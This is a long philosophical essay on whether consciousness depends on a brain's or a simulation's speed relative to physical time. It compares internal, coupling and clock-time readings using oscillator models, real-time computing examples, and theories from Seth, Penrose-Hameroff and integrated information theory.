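Matching the tempo of events, as opposed to the shape of their fluctuations, depends strongly on speed. A simple model is an oscillator in the brain that an outside rhythm can pull into step. Let f₀ be the oscillator's natural frequency, f the frequency of the rhythm, and φ the amount by which the oscillator trails the rhythm, measured as an angle. Then

dφ/dt = 2π[(f − f₀) − K sin φ],

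where K, in cycles per second, measures how strongly the rhythm pulls. The oscillator is locked when φ stops changing, which requires sin φ = (f − f₀)/K. Since a sine always lies between −1 and 1, locking is possible only when the two frequencies differ by at most K.

An oscillator with a natural frequency of 5 Hz and a coupling strength K of 1 Hz can lock to any rhythm between 4 and 6 Hz, including speech at five syllables per second. If the speaker speeds up to 5.5 Hz, the oscillator stays locked but trails by a twelfth of a cycle, or about 15 ms. At 7 Hz it can no longer lock, and it falls behind by a full cycle 1.7 times per second.

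Running the brain at k = 10 multiplies K as well as f₀ by ten, because both are rates inside the brain.

| System | Natural frequency | Locks between | Speech arrives at | Locked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain | 5 Hz | 4 and 6 Hz | 5 Hz | yes |
| Case A: brain and world at k = 10 | 50 Hz | 40 and 60 Hz | 50 Hz | yes |
| Case B: brain at k = 10, live speech | 50 Hz | 40 and 60 Hz | 5 Hz | no |
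| Case C: brain at k = 1/100, live speech | 0.05 Hz | 0.04 and 0.06 Hz | 5 Hz | no |

In case B the frequencies differ by 45 Hz, which is far more than the 10 Hz that the oscillator can tolerate. In case A the sped-up world restores the lock, as the rescaling result implies. The model also shows how much change of speed a listener could absorb. Live speech at 5 Hz stays within the locking range as long as k lies between about 0.83 and 1.25. (Experiments with time-compressed speech probe similar limits in living listeners.)

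However, a real brain has many rhythms, which weakens the case against the fast listener. At k = 10, a rhythm that normally runs at 0.5 Hz runs at 5 Hz, and it could lock to the syllables if it tolerates the same proportional mismatch. At normal speed, each cycle of that rhythm lasts 2 s, long enough for a phrase or a short sentence. The fast brain might therefore track the syllables of live speech with a rhythm suited to phrases. It would have lost the normal pairing between its processes and the units of speech, which is a more specific failure than losing contact with the world.

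### Deadlines

A broken lock shows that speed can end a useful link. A defender of the coupling reading needs the stronger claim that the link is part of what a mind does. Real-time computing, as in the airbag example, offers a model. Ritchie and Klein illustrate it in *Computing in the nick of time* with the arcade game Pac-Man, in its version for the Atari 2600, an early home console.

The console had no memory dedicated to the screen image, so the program had to supply the picture while the television was drawing it. The television drew a line every 63.6 microseconds (µs), whether or not the program was ready. Atari's graphics chip suited mazes in which the right half mirrored the left, but the halves stopped matching as soon as Pac-Man ate some of the dots. The program therefore had to replace the left half's data with the right half's while the beam was crossing the line. The processor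 couldn't do this quickly enough to draw round dots, so the dots were oblong.

In a simplified case, the replacement is due halfway along the line, about 32 µs after the line starts. A processor running the same program ten times faster would make the change after about 3 µs. The beam would have covered only a twentieth of the line, so most of the left half would show the wrong dots. A processor ten times slower would make the change nearly five lines late. Connecting the fast processor to a television that was also ten times faster would correct the picture.

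Ritchie and Klein conclude that the deadlines are part of the task, as with the airbag. They borrow engineers' distinction between three kinds of deadline. If a system misses a hard deadline, the whole system fails. It can occasionally miss a firm deadline without failing, but the late result is useless. With a soft deadline, a result becomes less useful the later it comes. By this scheme, catching a ball has a firm deadline and replying in a conversation has a soft one.

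They also consider the objection that computation can stay timeless if the time is written into the problem, by asking for answer A at time T. They reply that knowing when an answer is due doesn't explain how a machine reliably delivers it then. They describe real-time computing as sensitive to absolute time, but the deadlines in their account come from the devices a machine has to work with, so their view supports the coupling reading more than the clock reading. They suggest that the brain is a real-time system of this kind.

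They discuss how to explain computation and make no claim about consciousness. The mistimed console still runs its program and passes through all the usual states, but its picture is degraded. An argument from deadlines to consciousness would also have to assume that being conscious is itself a task with deadlines set by the surroundings. That is plausible for seeing a ball in time to catch it, but much less so for having a headache or remembering a tune.

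In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) similarly argued that a creature isn't intelligent in practice if it can't work out what is happening in time to act on it, however complex its brain. He stressed that only relative speed counts. If all the events that mattered to a creature unfolded a hundred times more slowly, its intelligence could slow down by the same factor without loss, but the slowed creature would be helpless in our world.

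Dennett also imagined two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans and string and a million times slower than the other. At that rate, one second of activity would take more than eleven days. Only the fast machine could guide a body through the world, and Dennett thought this difference could justify calling only that machine a mind. Yet he also held that a system has a mind because of the pattern of transitions among its states, and the slow machine has the same pattern. Someone who thinks a system can have experiences without being able to act quickly enough to deal with its surroundings can accept everything Dennett wrote about speed and still hold that the slow machine has experiences.

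### Time to plan

Relative speed may also help explain why consciousness evolved. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Matthias Michel argue that conscious vision takes at least 350 ms to form, which makes it too slow to guide quick reactions. Unconscious vision handles those. Slow vision is useful to an animal that can see things from far away. Fish see only a short distance because water scatters light. When animals moved onto land, their visual range grew about a hundredfold, which gave them time to compare possible actions. Fleming and Michel propose that animals then needed a way to tell what they were seeing from what they were imagining, and they link the origin of conscious vision to this ability.

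Suppose, for illustration, that conscious vision takes 0.4 s and a predator approaches at 5 m/s. A fish that first sees it 2 m away has 0.4 s before it arrives, which leaves no time to think. A land animal that first sees it 200 m away has 40 s. If the land animal's brain ran at k = 1/100, its conscious vision would take 40 s and it would be no better off than the fish. On this account, the usefulness of conscious vision depends on the ratio between the brain's delay and the time available to act.

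The evidence that conscious vision is slow comes mostly from experiments in which a later event changes how people see an earlier one. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog showed people a stream of paired lines in which the lines of the first pair were slightly offset. Viewers could identify the direction of the offset about 75% of the time. When a pair with the opposite offset appeared up to 450 ms later, they could only guess. Fleming and Michel infer that viewers were not yet conscious of the first pair when the later one appeared.

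Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams, in *On the speed of conscious perception*, object that this confuses an integration window with a delay. Someone might see the first pair early, then have that experience revised when the second pair arrives. Both accounts predict the same answers, so behaviour alone can't show which is right. Turner and colleagues also ask why consciousness should take so long when people can judge whether something is animate in about 150 ms and repeat strings of random speech sounds in about 200 ms.

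Other critics go further and hold that perception is conscious early, in a rough form that the brain keeps updating. They cite experiments by Lachter and colleagues in which a second image masked the first. People who answered quickly did much better than those who answered slowly, which suggests that people had the information briefly and then lost it. Fleming and Michel's supporters could reply that unconscious vision guided the quick answers. Browning and Veit (2026) dispute the evolutionary part of the theory. In *Evolution, time, and the observer*, they argue from the senses of aquatic animals that consciousness may be older than life on land.

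For any timescale criterion, a figure of 450 ms means different things depending on whether it is a window or a delay. If it is a window, the brain combines inputs over that span and may be conscious throughout, whereas if it is a delay, consciousness begins only at the end. Even if Fleming and Michel are right on every point, they have explained only why conscious vision was worth having. Just as an eye is still an eye in a dark room, an animal's conscious vision needn't disappear when its surroundings become too fast for it to be useful.

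### Simulated worlds and smaller bodies

The coupling reading also needs a rule for which surroundings count. Kanai and Ma allow that consciousness might depend on a body, an environment and the timing of the exchanges between them, in which case a simulation would have to include all of these, as case A does. But Northoff and his co-author sometimes seem to require more, because they describe human time as nested within the time of the world as a whole, and a simulated world at k = 10 is a small and unusual part of it. If only the wider physical world counts, case A fails along with case B.

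That stricter demand fits badly with the study of film viewers, which Northoff helped to conduct. The viewers heard only recordings of the actors, yet Kumar and colleagues found that the brain's timescales followed those of the speech. A recorded voice reaches the brain as a pattern of sound, and a simulated speaker could supply the same pattern. In the locking model, too, only the frequency and strength of the rhythm matter, whatever produces it.

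A fast brain could recover some of its coupling to the physical world by using a smaller body. If a robot shrinks to a tenth of its size and its limbs move at the same speed in metres per second, each movement takes a tenth of the time. At k = 10, a robot 17 cm tall would therefore reach, turn and walk at a pace its brain registered as normal. Its limbs, if they kept the same shape and material, would also vibrate about ten times faster, so they could respond quickly enough.

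Shrinking the robot and its surroundings tenfold does not make objects land in a tenth of the time, because the time an object takes to fall grows with the square root of the height. A cup that drops 1 m takes 0.45 s to land. A miniature cup that drops 10 cm takes 0.14 s, which the fast brain registers as 1.4 s, as though gravity were a tenth of its usual strength. For the fall to last 0.45 s of simulated time, the drop would have to be 1 cm, but a robot a hundredth of normal size would move its limbs too quickly for a brain at k = 10, so no single size restores every ratio. Human speech would also still reach a smaller robot at five syllables per second, although small, fast robots could talk to one another at fifty.

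A brain can be in step with its limbs but out of step with falling objects and its neighbours, so a theorist who makes coupling a condition of consciousness has to say which kind of coupling matters and why.

### Dreams and isolation

Dreaming is the most familiar counterexample. A dreamer has vivid experiences with her eyes closed, and the timing of events in her dream generally doesn't match the timing of events in the bedroom. People who float in dark, silent isolation tanks also remain conscious, although they have almost nothing outside their bodies to keep pace with. Golesorkhi and colleagues suggest that such experiences might draw on the brain's own spontaneous activity, which can act as a kind of input and which they connect with mind-wandering and hearing voices. This inner input is strongest in the regions with the longest windows.

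One reply is that the sleeper is still coupled to her body, because her brain still receives signals from her heart and lungs and, on the coupling reading, the body is part of the environment. But a simulated brain at k = 10 can have a simulated body at k = 10, with a heart that beats ten times faster. If coupling to the body is enough, that brain could lose track of live speech, as in case B, and still meet the criterion.

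A defender might instead say that consciousness requires only the ability to couple with the surroundings, which the sleeper has because she could follow speech if she woke up. But the fast brain could also follow speech if someone provided it at 40 to 60 Hz. To exclude the fast brain, the defender must explain why the ability to lock to the ordinary world supports consciousness but the ability to lock to a faster one does not.

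A third reply appeals to the brain's history. *Augmenting Human Selves Through Artificial Agents* (Northoff, Fraser and colleagues, 2022) uses "alignment" to cover both an agent's moment-to-moment adaptation and the long-term shaping of its inner structure by its culture and evolutionary past. A dreamer's brain has been through all of this. But a simulation copied from an adult brain inherits the resulting structure and keeps it at any speed. Someone could insist that the copy itself must have lived in step with the world, though it is unclear why that should matter if the resulting brains work in the same way.

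Each of these replies loosens the criterion so that the dreamer meets it, but then at least some brains that run at the wrong speed for their surroundings meet it too.

### Losing the world without losing consciousness

Northoff and colleagues describe some effects of poor coupling in living people. They report that people with schizophrenia have trouble synchronizing with music and with their social surroundings, and they link this to delusions and hallucinations. They say that people with depression become shut in with their own thoughts. These are serious disturbances of experience, but the patients are conscious. The mismatch is also much smaller than a tenfold change of speed, so these cases don't settle what would happen in case B.

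Suppose an operator runs a simulated woman and her world at k = 10, then switches her eyes and ears to live cameras and microphones. The people she sees would appear to move at a tenth of their usual speed, and a 3 s sentence would seem to last 30 s. At the moment of the switch, nothing inside her brain has changed. She could notice the slowdown, complain about it and give up following what anyone said. If coupling were necessary for consciousness, she would lose consciousness while describing her situation correctly. A sceptic who denies that a simulated person's reports are evidence of experience should also doubt that she was conscious before the switch, when her coupling was perfect.

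In case C she would lose much more. At k = 1/100, a car that takes 10 s to reach her would seem to her to arrive in a tenth of a second, and a conversation would be a faint, rapid noise. She couldn't protect herself or interact with anyone, and Dennett would be right to call her helpless. But she could still see the hills on the horizon, because they stay in place long enough for her to look at them. She could also remember her childhood or worry about the car.

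These cases do not rule out a weaker version of the coupling reading, on which coupling helps to determine what an experience is of. A burst of activity that lasts one integration window may count as hearing a syllable only in a brain whose windows are about as long as syllables. The woman in case B would then still hear something when her neighbours spoke, perhaps a series of long, wavering tones, but not words.

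## The case that physical time itself matters

Neither the ratios between durations inside a brain nor the brain's fit with its surroundings gives the second any special status as a unit of time. An argument that seconds themselves matter has to come from physics, and the existing arguments often combine two claims. The *continuity claim* is that consciousness needs a physical process that changes continuously, at whatever rate. The *duration claim* is that it needs a process that lasts a particular number of seconds. Only the duration claim leads to the clock reading.

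A machine could satisfy the continuity claim but not the duration claim, or the reverse. Voltages in the BrainScaleS-2 chip, which is accelerated analogue hardware, rise and fall smoothly at 1,000 times biological speed. A similar machine with billions of circuits would satisfy the continuity claim. It would fail the duration claim, because an act of integration that takes a living brain 100 to 300 ms would take this machine 0.1 to 0.3 ms. A digital simulation running in real time would satisfy the duration claim but fail the continuity claim.

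| System | Do the modelled neurons change continuously? | Time taken by a 100 to 300 ms process |
|---|---|---|
| Living brain | yes | 100 to 300 ms |
| Analogue machine at k = 1,000 | yes | 0.1 to 0.3 ms |
| Digital simulation at k = 1 | no | 100 to 300 ms |
| Digital simulation at k = 10 | no | 10 to 30 ms |

The voltages inside a digital computer change smoothly too, so the continuity claim has to be about the quantity that represents the neuron's voltage. In the analogue machine that quantity is a physical voltage, whereas in a digital computer it is a stored number that, with steps of 0.1 ms, jumps 10,000 times per simulated second.

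### A program fixes only the order of its steps

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols one step at a time, following fixed rules that determine which step comes next but not when. Seth writes in a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps and the algorithm would be the same.

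Seth contrasts this with living brains. The second law of thermodynamics pushes any organized system towards disorder, and cells must use energy continually to resist this. Their chemistry, perhaps a billion reactions per second in each cell, supports the slower activity of neurons, which supports experience. Seth adds that experience flows rather than jumping from one state to the next. In an essay for Big Think, he concludes that if consciousness is inseparable from physical time, algorithms alone can't produce it.

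Turing's definition does imply that a program has no particular duration, but a computer running the program takes a definite number of seconds, just as a brain does. Seth accepts this, and points out that computers use a great deal of energy to keep their ones and zeros from decaying. His contrast therefore shows that a program is an incomplete description of the machine that runs it. He still needs a reason to think that what the program leaves out matters to consciousness.

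The flow of experience is a weak reason to think that physical time itself matters. A process can represent something continuous without being continuous, as a printed sentence does when it describes a river. Simulation steps are also very short compared with the durations in theories of consciousness. For example, a 100 ms integration window contains 1,000 steps of 0.1 ms. The connection between consciousness and life is a more promising reason, but it bears on speed only if some vital process keeps the same pace when the brain speeds up or slows down.

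The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew a similar contrast in the 1990s, when he argued that minds are dynamical systems and not digital computers. He held that time in a digital computer is only the order of steps, while in a dynamical system the amount of time that passes also matters. For example, a neuron with a membrane time constant of 20 ms loses about 39% of a small voltage change in 10 ms and about 63% in 20 ms, so predicting its voltage requires knowing how much time has passed.

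Van Gelder and Robert Port argued that models of the mind built from discrete steps leave something out, because cognition takes place in real time. *The Place of Time in Cognition*, a reply to them, identifies two arguments in their case, one that the mind passes through a continuous series of states and the other that the timing of events always matters to how the mind works. These are close to the continuity and duration claims, but they concern cognition in general.

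Van Gelder and Port inferred that mental states are continuous from the fact that cognitive processes are physical. The reply is that this does not follow, because every mental state could be a physical state without every physical change being a mental change. Between two nearby moments, neurotransmitters drift slightly further across the gaps between neurons and muscle fibres contract imperceptibly, but the person may be thinking exactly the same thing.

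The reply also draws on the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that duration is a property of the physical system that carries out a thought, not of the kind of thought. On his view, even if every possible creature took exactly the same time to divide 256 by 16 in its head, that duration would not be part of what it is to divide 256 by 16. He thought reaction times were useful mainly as evidence about which of two procedures a person was following.

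Pylyshyn's view is more convincing for arithmetic than for experience. It doesn't matter whether a division takes one second or two, but a pain that lasts two seconds seems different from one that lasts one. A defender of the duration claim can therefore reject the comparison with arithmetic. But this doesn't establish the claim, because the difference between the two pains might depend on how much of the brain's own activity each one spans.

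Timing can also matter to a system when no particular duration in seconds is special. *The Place of Time in Cognition* describes experiments in which the neuroscientist Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. At low speeds, people could keep the fingers moving either in step or in opposition. Above a certain speed, they could comfortably keep up only one of the two patterns. If a person's critical rate were 2 Hz, though, a copy whose brain and body both ran ten times as fast (k = 10) would switch at 20 Hz.

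### Why physical time leaves room for digital consciousness

Campero and colleagues classify continuity and duration separately. They grade objections to digital consciousness by strength. A degree 1 objection implies that consciousness depends on something besides computational structure as usually defined, but leaves digital consciousness possible. A degree 2 objection raises serious practical obstacles, and a degree 3 objection implies that digital consciousness is impossible.

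Campero and colleagues place the need for analogue processing at degree 3 but the need for physical time only at degree 1, because they think a richer definition of computation could include timing. A digital computer could meet such a definition, since an engineer can choose how fast it runs. If consciousness requires a process to last 100 ms, a simulation that fails at k = 10 might pass at k = 1. Speed is still a practical obstacle for the largest models, which run much slower than real time.

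If consciousness requires analogue processing, however, a digital computer can't be conscious at any speed. Analogue hardware might still qualify, so the objection doesn't rule out all artificial consciousness.

Campero and colleagues also compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the same algorithm on a wall. The description can preserve the order of the states, with each one to the right of the last, but nothing happens on the wall. This is a good reason to think that order alone isn't enough and that the states must occur one after another in time, but it doesn't show how quickly. A defender of the internal reading can agree that the wall has no experiences, because it has no processes whose durations could stand in any ratio.

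### How much does continuity matter?

A digital simulation can come very close to a continuous process. Suppose a neuron's voltage decays with a time constant of 20 ms. After 20 ms, the true value is 36.79% of the starting value. A program that advances in steps of 0.1 ms removes 0.5% of the remaining voltage at each step and gets 36.70%. With steps of 0.01 ms, it gets 36.78%. Real neurons are noisy, so once the simulation's error is much smaller than the noise, it is hard to see how that error could determine whether there is any experience.

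Someone might reply that some continuous processes lie beyond digital computation. Campero and colleagues cite Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed that some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can calculate to arbitrary precision. But nobody has shown that the brain relies on such equations, or that consciousness would depend on them if it did.

Seth's own reply is that a simulation isn't the thing it simulates, however accurate it is. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, and a closer approximation wouldn't change that. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates an adding machine really adds. Seth agrees that a simulated brain would be conscious if the right computation were enough for consciousness. The dispute is therefore about whether computation is enough for consciousness, as it is for addition, and the size of the time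 steps doesn't settle that.

According to other theories, the brain does compute, but in a way that a digital machine can't reproduce. Seth cites the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who holds that neural computation mixes continuous signals with discrete ones and so depends more on its material than digital computation does. Another idea is "mortal computation", the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation that depends on one particular piece of hardware and ends when that hardware fails. Seth points out that this could make digital consciousness unlikely even if consciousness is computational.

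None of these views requires a particular speed. Seth lists continuous processes, electromagnetic fields and fine-grained timing among the things consciousness may depend on, and he leaves open whether some non-biological material could provide them. A fast analogue machine might have all of them. So the continuity claim, if true, is a reason to deny that a digital simulation could be conscious at any speed, but it does not support the clock-time reading.

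### How physics can fix a duration

Van Gelder's favourite example, the governor of a steam engine, shows what an argument for the duration claim would need. The governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms attached to a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When the engine slows down, they drop and open the valve. Van Gelder argued that the device controls the engine without calculating anything.

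The governor also has a timescale that the engine's speed doesn't affect. If the arms have length l and the spindle turns at Ω radians per second, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g/(lΩ²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². With arms 25 cm long, the angle is 60° at about 85 turns per minute. At 850 turns per minute, the arms would stand almost horizontal, at 89.7°, and the valve would stay nearly closed. Gravity doesn't get stronger when the engine runs faster, so the sped-up governor behaves differently. To get 60° again, an engineer would have to shorten the arms to 2.5 mm.

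A theory of consciousness could support the duration claim if a constant of nature entered its mechanism in this way. The theory of the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff comes closest. It concerns quantum superposition, in which a particle or a larger object is in two arrangements at once. Penrose proposed that when the two arrangements place mass in different positions, the superposition is unstable and collapses into one of them by itself, after a time of roughly

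τ ≈ ħ/E.

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements. E increases with the mass involved and with the distance between that mass's positions in the two arrangements. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that such collapses occur in microtubules, which are protein filaments inside neurons, and produce moments of conscious experience.

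Suppose one of these moments takes 25 ms, the length of one cycle of a 40 Hz brain rhythm. Then

E ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s)/(0.025 s) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ J.

This is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Many physicists doubt that a warm brain could sustain such a delicate superposition for 25 ms.

If the theory is right, a programmer can't choose how long a collapse takes. If a brain's electrical activity were sped up to k = 10 while the superposed matter stayed the same, each cycle of the 40 Hz rhythm would take 2.5 ms, but a collapse would still take 25 ms, or ten cycles. To fit one collapse into each cycle again, the brain would need ten times the energy in each collapse, about 4 × 10⁻³² J. It might get this by involving ten times as many of the same proteins, if each contributed equally.

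The theory therefore ties seconds to energy, which gives the clock reading some support. But it doesn't set a minimum duration for consciousness, because a system with more energy in each collapse would have shorter moments of experience. It also doesn't clearly favour the clock reading over the internal one, because the brain whose collapses take ten cycles also has different ratios among its own processes, and so would fail on both readings.

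A digital simulation doesn't undergo the required kind of collapse, whether it runs at k = 1 or k = 10, because its simulated proteins have no mass. This is true even if the program calculates ħ/E from those proteins and makes the simulated collapse take 25 ms of simulated time. Campero and colleagues leave open how strong an objection quantum theories raise, because a quantum computer might meet the theories' requirements and they aren't sure whether to count it as digital.

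Electromagnetic field theories also depend on physics that a program doesn't reproduce. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden, who holds one such theory, proposes that conscious experience belongs to the single electromagnetic field that the brain's neurons produce together. Supporters cite studies in which neurons that process a visual stimulus fire in synchrony when an animal attends to it, since synchronized firing makes the field stronger. But the synchrony could equally matter because of how it changes neurons' effects on one another through their synapses, and the field could be a side effect.

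The speed of light is a constant in these theories, so it could in principle set a timescale, but that timescale is far too short to matter at ordinary values of k. Light crosses 15 cm of empty space in half a nanosecond. Even at k = 1,000, a cycle of the 40 Hz rhythm lasts 25 microseconds, 50,000 times as long. The electric field at any moment depends almost entirely on where the charges are. A physical copy of a brain that moved the same charges through the same positions ten times faster would have nearly the same series of field patterns.

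A digital computer also has an electromagnetic field, but the field's shape depends on the layout of the chips, not on the brain that the program describes. McFadden concludes that conventional computers will never be conscious. By the same reasoning, the fast analogue machine probably would not be conscious either. Its voltages follow the equations of neurons, but its circuits lie flat on silicon, so their field would be quite different from a brain's.

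### The pace of decay

Seth's connection between consciousness and life suggests that decay may be another process that does not slow down with the brain. As an invented example, suppose a certain protein in a neuron lasts ten days before the cell must replace it. If the neuron's activity ran at k = 1/100 and the protein still lasted ten days by the clock, the cell would get through only 2.4 hours' worth of normal activity before it needed a new one. A very slow brain would therefore spend most of its effort on repairs.

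Decay of this kind would put a lower limit on a living brain's speed but no upper limit, and it doesn't explain why a conscious process should last 100 ms. Ordinary computers face a similar constraint, because the charge that stores each bit in their main memory leaks away, and the hardware typically has to rewrite it every 64 ms or so, however fast the program runs. Anyone who thinks that outpacing decay helps to make a system conscious has to explain why it does so in a cell but not in a computer. Seth's answer is that a cell continually makes and maintains itself, whereas a computer doesn't. That argument is based on life, so it would apply to a computer at any speed.

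Seth gives the example of a finding by the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful metabolic by-products. If a brain's signals ran ten times faster but its chemistry didn't, these neurons would fire at the wrong times to prevent that build-up. This is a good objection to a brain whose parts run at different speeds, but the internal reading already excludes such a brain. It doesn't count against a brain whose chemistry speeds up too.

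### Integrated information theory and the computer's clock

Under integrated information theory, the relevant timescale is the one at which a system's causal power is greatest, so the theory requires no particular number of milliseconds. It measures this power with a quantity called Φ, which reflects how far the causal powers of the whole system exceed those of its parts. The value of Φ depends on the grain of the analysis, meaning the units chosen (such as single neurons or groups of them) and the length of the time step.

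Suppose, with invented figures, that a brain's Φ is 8 with a time step of 10 ms, 20 with a step of 100 ms and 5 with a step of 1 s. The theory would then place its experience at the 100 ms grain. To calculate these values, a researcher needs the probability that the system will move from each of its states to each other state within one time step. Write P(Δ) for the table of these probabilities when the step is Δ. In a physical copy that runs uniformly k times as fast, with its noise scaled to match,

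Pₖ(Δ/k) = P(Δ),

because the copy does in Δ/k seconds whatever the original does in Δ. At k = 10, the copy therefore has a Φ of 8 at 1 ms, 20 at 10 ms and 5 at 100 ms. The best grain shrinks from 100 ms to 10 ms and the causal structure stays the same. So for a physical brain, the theory agrees with the internal reading. The estimate of 100 to 300 ms for humans is uncertain, since calculating Φ for a whole brain is far beyond anyone's means.

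The theory treats a simulated brain very differently, because it applies to the physical parts of the computer and not to the neurons in the program. Campero and colleagues explain this with an example from the theory's literature. Three small devices, each with three on-off units, count eight inputs and then produce an output. They all go through the same cycle of eight overall states, but their units are connected differently. The units of one device form a single whole with a rich causal structure, those of another form a whole with a sparser structure, and those of the third split into smaller pieces with very little causal structure. Devices that behave identically and go through the same states in the same order can therefore have very different values of Φ.

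In a digital simulation, many neurons share the same hardware. Lu and colleagues' human-scale simulation put about six million neurons on each graphics processor. One simulated neuron affects another only because the processor fetches numbers, changes them and stores the results. Campero and colleagues report that Φ is therefore low for a conventional computer at every level of description. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch similarly hold that a computer simulating a brain would have causal structure only at the scale of its own clock.

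That clock typically ticks about a billion times per second, so simulating 100 ms of brain activity takes 100 million ticks at k = 1 and 10 million at k = 10. Slowing the program down makes each simulated event last longer, but the processor does the same things in the same order, so the computer gains no causal structure at the scale of 100 ms. But if hardware had a separate physical circuit for each neuron, connected like a real brain, and its causal structure matched the brain's, then under the theory its experience would have a grain of 0.1 to 0.3 ms at k = 1,000.

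### Which theories support the clock reading?

The last row of this table adds a theory that requires a process to last 100 to 300 ms of clock time but includes no mechanism to explain why.

| Theory | What sets the duration? | Physical brain sped up to k = 10 | Digital simulation on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity claim | nothing in particular | can be conscious | not conscious at any speed |
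| Penrose and Hameroff | energy, through ħ/E | can be conscious if each collapse has ten times the energy | not conscious at any speed |
| Electromagnetic field theories | nothing, at ordinary speeds | can be conscious | not conscious at any speed |
| Integrated information theory | the grain with the greatest causal power | conscious, at a grain ten times finer | little or no consciousness at any speed |
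| Bare clock requirement | the stated figure | not conscious | can be conscious at k = 1 but not at k = 10 |

The first four theories give reasons to doubt that a digital simulation could be conscious, but those reasons apply equally to a simulation that runs in real time. Of the four, only Penrose and Hameroff's has a physical constant that sets a duration on the scale of milliseconds, and even that duration varies with energy. Only the bare requirement makes the speed of a digital simulation decisive, and it has no physical explanation.

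If defenders of the clock reading appeal to the physics of fields, collapses or causal structure, a digital brain is already unconscious at k = 1, so its speed can't affect whether it is conscious. If they allow that a program can produce consciousness, they need to explain why it must also run at its usual speed. A physical constant could explain this only if it affected what the program does, but a program goes through the same states at every speed.

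## Paused, stepped and time-shared simulations

The clock, internal and coupling readings all assume that a system has one tempo, which the speed factor k measures. A living brain comes close to having one, because its neurons are all changing all the time. A digital simulation has a tempo only on average, because the machine does its arithmetic in bursts with waits between them. The order of the arithmetic within a burst needn't match anything in a brain.

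### One millisecond on a serial processor

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model of 1,000 neurons advances in steps of 1 ms on a processor that updates one neuron at a time, taking 1 microsecond (µs) for each. Neurons 1, 500 and 1,000 all fire in the step from 100 ms to 101 ms of model time.

| Clock time since the step began | What the processor does | Simulated time on the counter |
|---|---|---|
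| 0 to 1 µs | updates neuron 1 and records that it fired | 100 ms |
| 499 to 500 µs | updates neuron 500 and records that it fired | 100 ms |
| 999 to 1,000 µs | updates neuron 1,000 and records that it fired | 100 ms |
| 1,000 to 2,000 µs | delivers the three spikes to the neurons that receive them | 100 ms |
| 2,000 µs | clears the records and advances the counter | 101 ms |

The three spikes are simultaneous in the model because they carry the same time stamp, but on the processor the first was ready 999 µs before the last. The step takes 2 ms, so k is 1/2, but no value of k converts a simulated interval of zero into 999 µs.

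The program could update the neurons in any order and get the same numbers, apart from rounding, because each update uses only values from the end of the previous step. If four processors took 250 neurons each, the spikes of neurons 500 and 1,000 would both be ready 250 µs into the step, and neuron 1's would still be ready after 1 µs.

Most computers also share their processors among several jobs. Suppose the operating system switches to another program for 10 ms just after the update of neuron 600. The third spike is then ready almost 11 ms after the first. Simulating 100 ms takes 210 ms of clock time instead of 200 ms, and k drops from 0.5 to about 0.48. The simulation never runs at that speed, because its counter stands still for a while and then jumps.

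This creates a problem for the internal reading, because a stepped simulation keeps the brain's timing ratios only on its own counter. Measured with a physical clock, the ratios among the updates depend on how many processors the machine has and what else it is running. Someone who says that case A (a brain, body and world simulated together at k = 10) meets the criterion on the internal reading must therefore mean the ratios among simulated events. This is easy for a functionalist to accept but harder for anyone who thinks consciousness belongs to the physical machine.

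### What happens during a pause?

In case D, an operator pauses a simulated brain for a year. The philosopher Derek Shiller has raised a version in which a computation stops for a thousand years. In The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano imagines slowing a computer to one clock cycle a year while it runs an artificial neural network that someone claims is conscious. He asks, "Would the AI be frozen in a subjective state for a year?"

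Slowing the clock amounts to pausing the machine repeatedly. After each tick, the transistors switch in less than a billionth of a second and then hold still until the next tick. A slower clock lengthens the wait but doesn't slow the switching. At a billion ticks per second, the 2 ms step above takes two million ticks. At one tick a year, those ticks would take two million years to simulate a single millisecond, and nearly all of that time would be spent waiting. Even at full speed the circuits spend part of each tick waiting, so an answer to Shiller's case also has to work for Buonomano's and for an ordinary computer.

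It is hard to answer yes to Buonomano's question. An operator could copy the network's state onto a disk and switch off the machine. If a frozen state were an experience, the disk would be having an experience. Campero and colleagues' description of an algorithm on a wall raises the same difficulty, because nothing is happening on the disk or on the wall.

A functionalist will probably say that the simulated person feels no gap, because the pause changes none of her states and so leaves no trace in her memory. Her testimony is poor evidence, though, because the program's states determine what she says, and she would report an unbroken experience whether or not she had one. A comparison with recorded music is more helpful. A listener notices when a recording stops because her own brain keeps running. In case D, no part of the simulated person keeps running, so nothing in her could register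 the pause.

This answer implies that the physical parts of one experience can be a thousand years apart. If the pause falls in the middle of a one-second pain, the pain starts before it and finishes after it, with nobody in pain in between. An operator could also run each step on a different machine in a different country and send the results on by post. Anyone who accepts that an experience can continue after a pause will find it difficult to say how much scattering would break it up.

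Another possible answer is that experience occurs only while the machine is updating. This is compatible with her feeling no gap, and it fits the idea that experience is something that happens. But it is hard to say what counts as an update. If each tick counts, experience flickers on and off a billion times a second. If only a completed step counts, we can't say whether she is conscious during the 10 ms interruption after neuron 600, when the step is partly done. The timing of her experience would also vary with the hardware. Buonomano makes the related point that the states within one time step don't all change together in real time, and that their spread depends on the type of chip and the number of its cores. Conscious states would then depend on hardware details that make no difference to the network's inputs and outputs.

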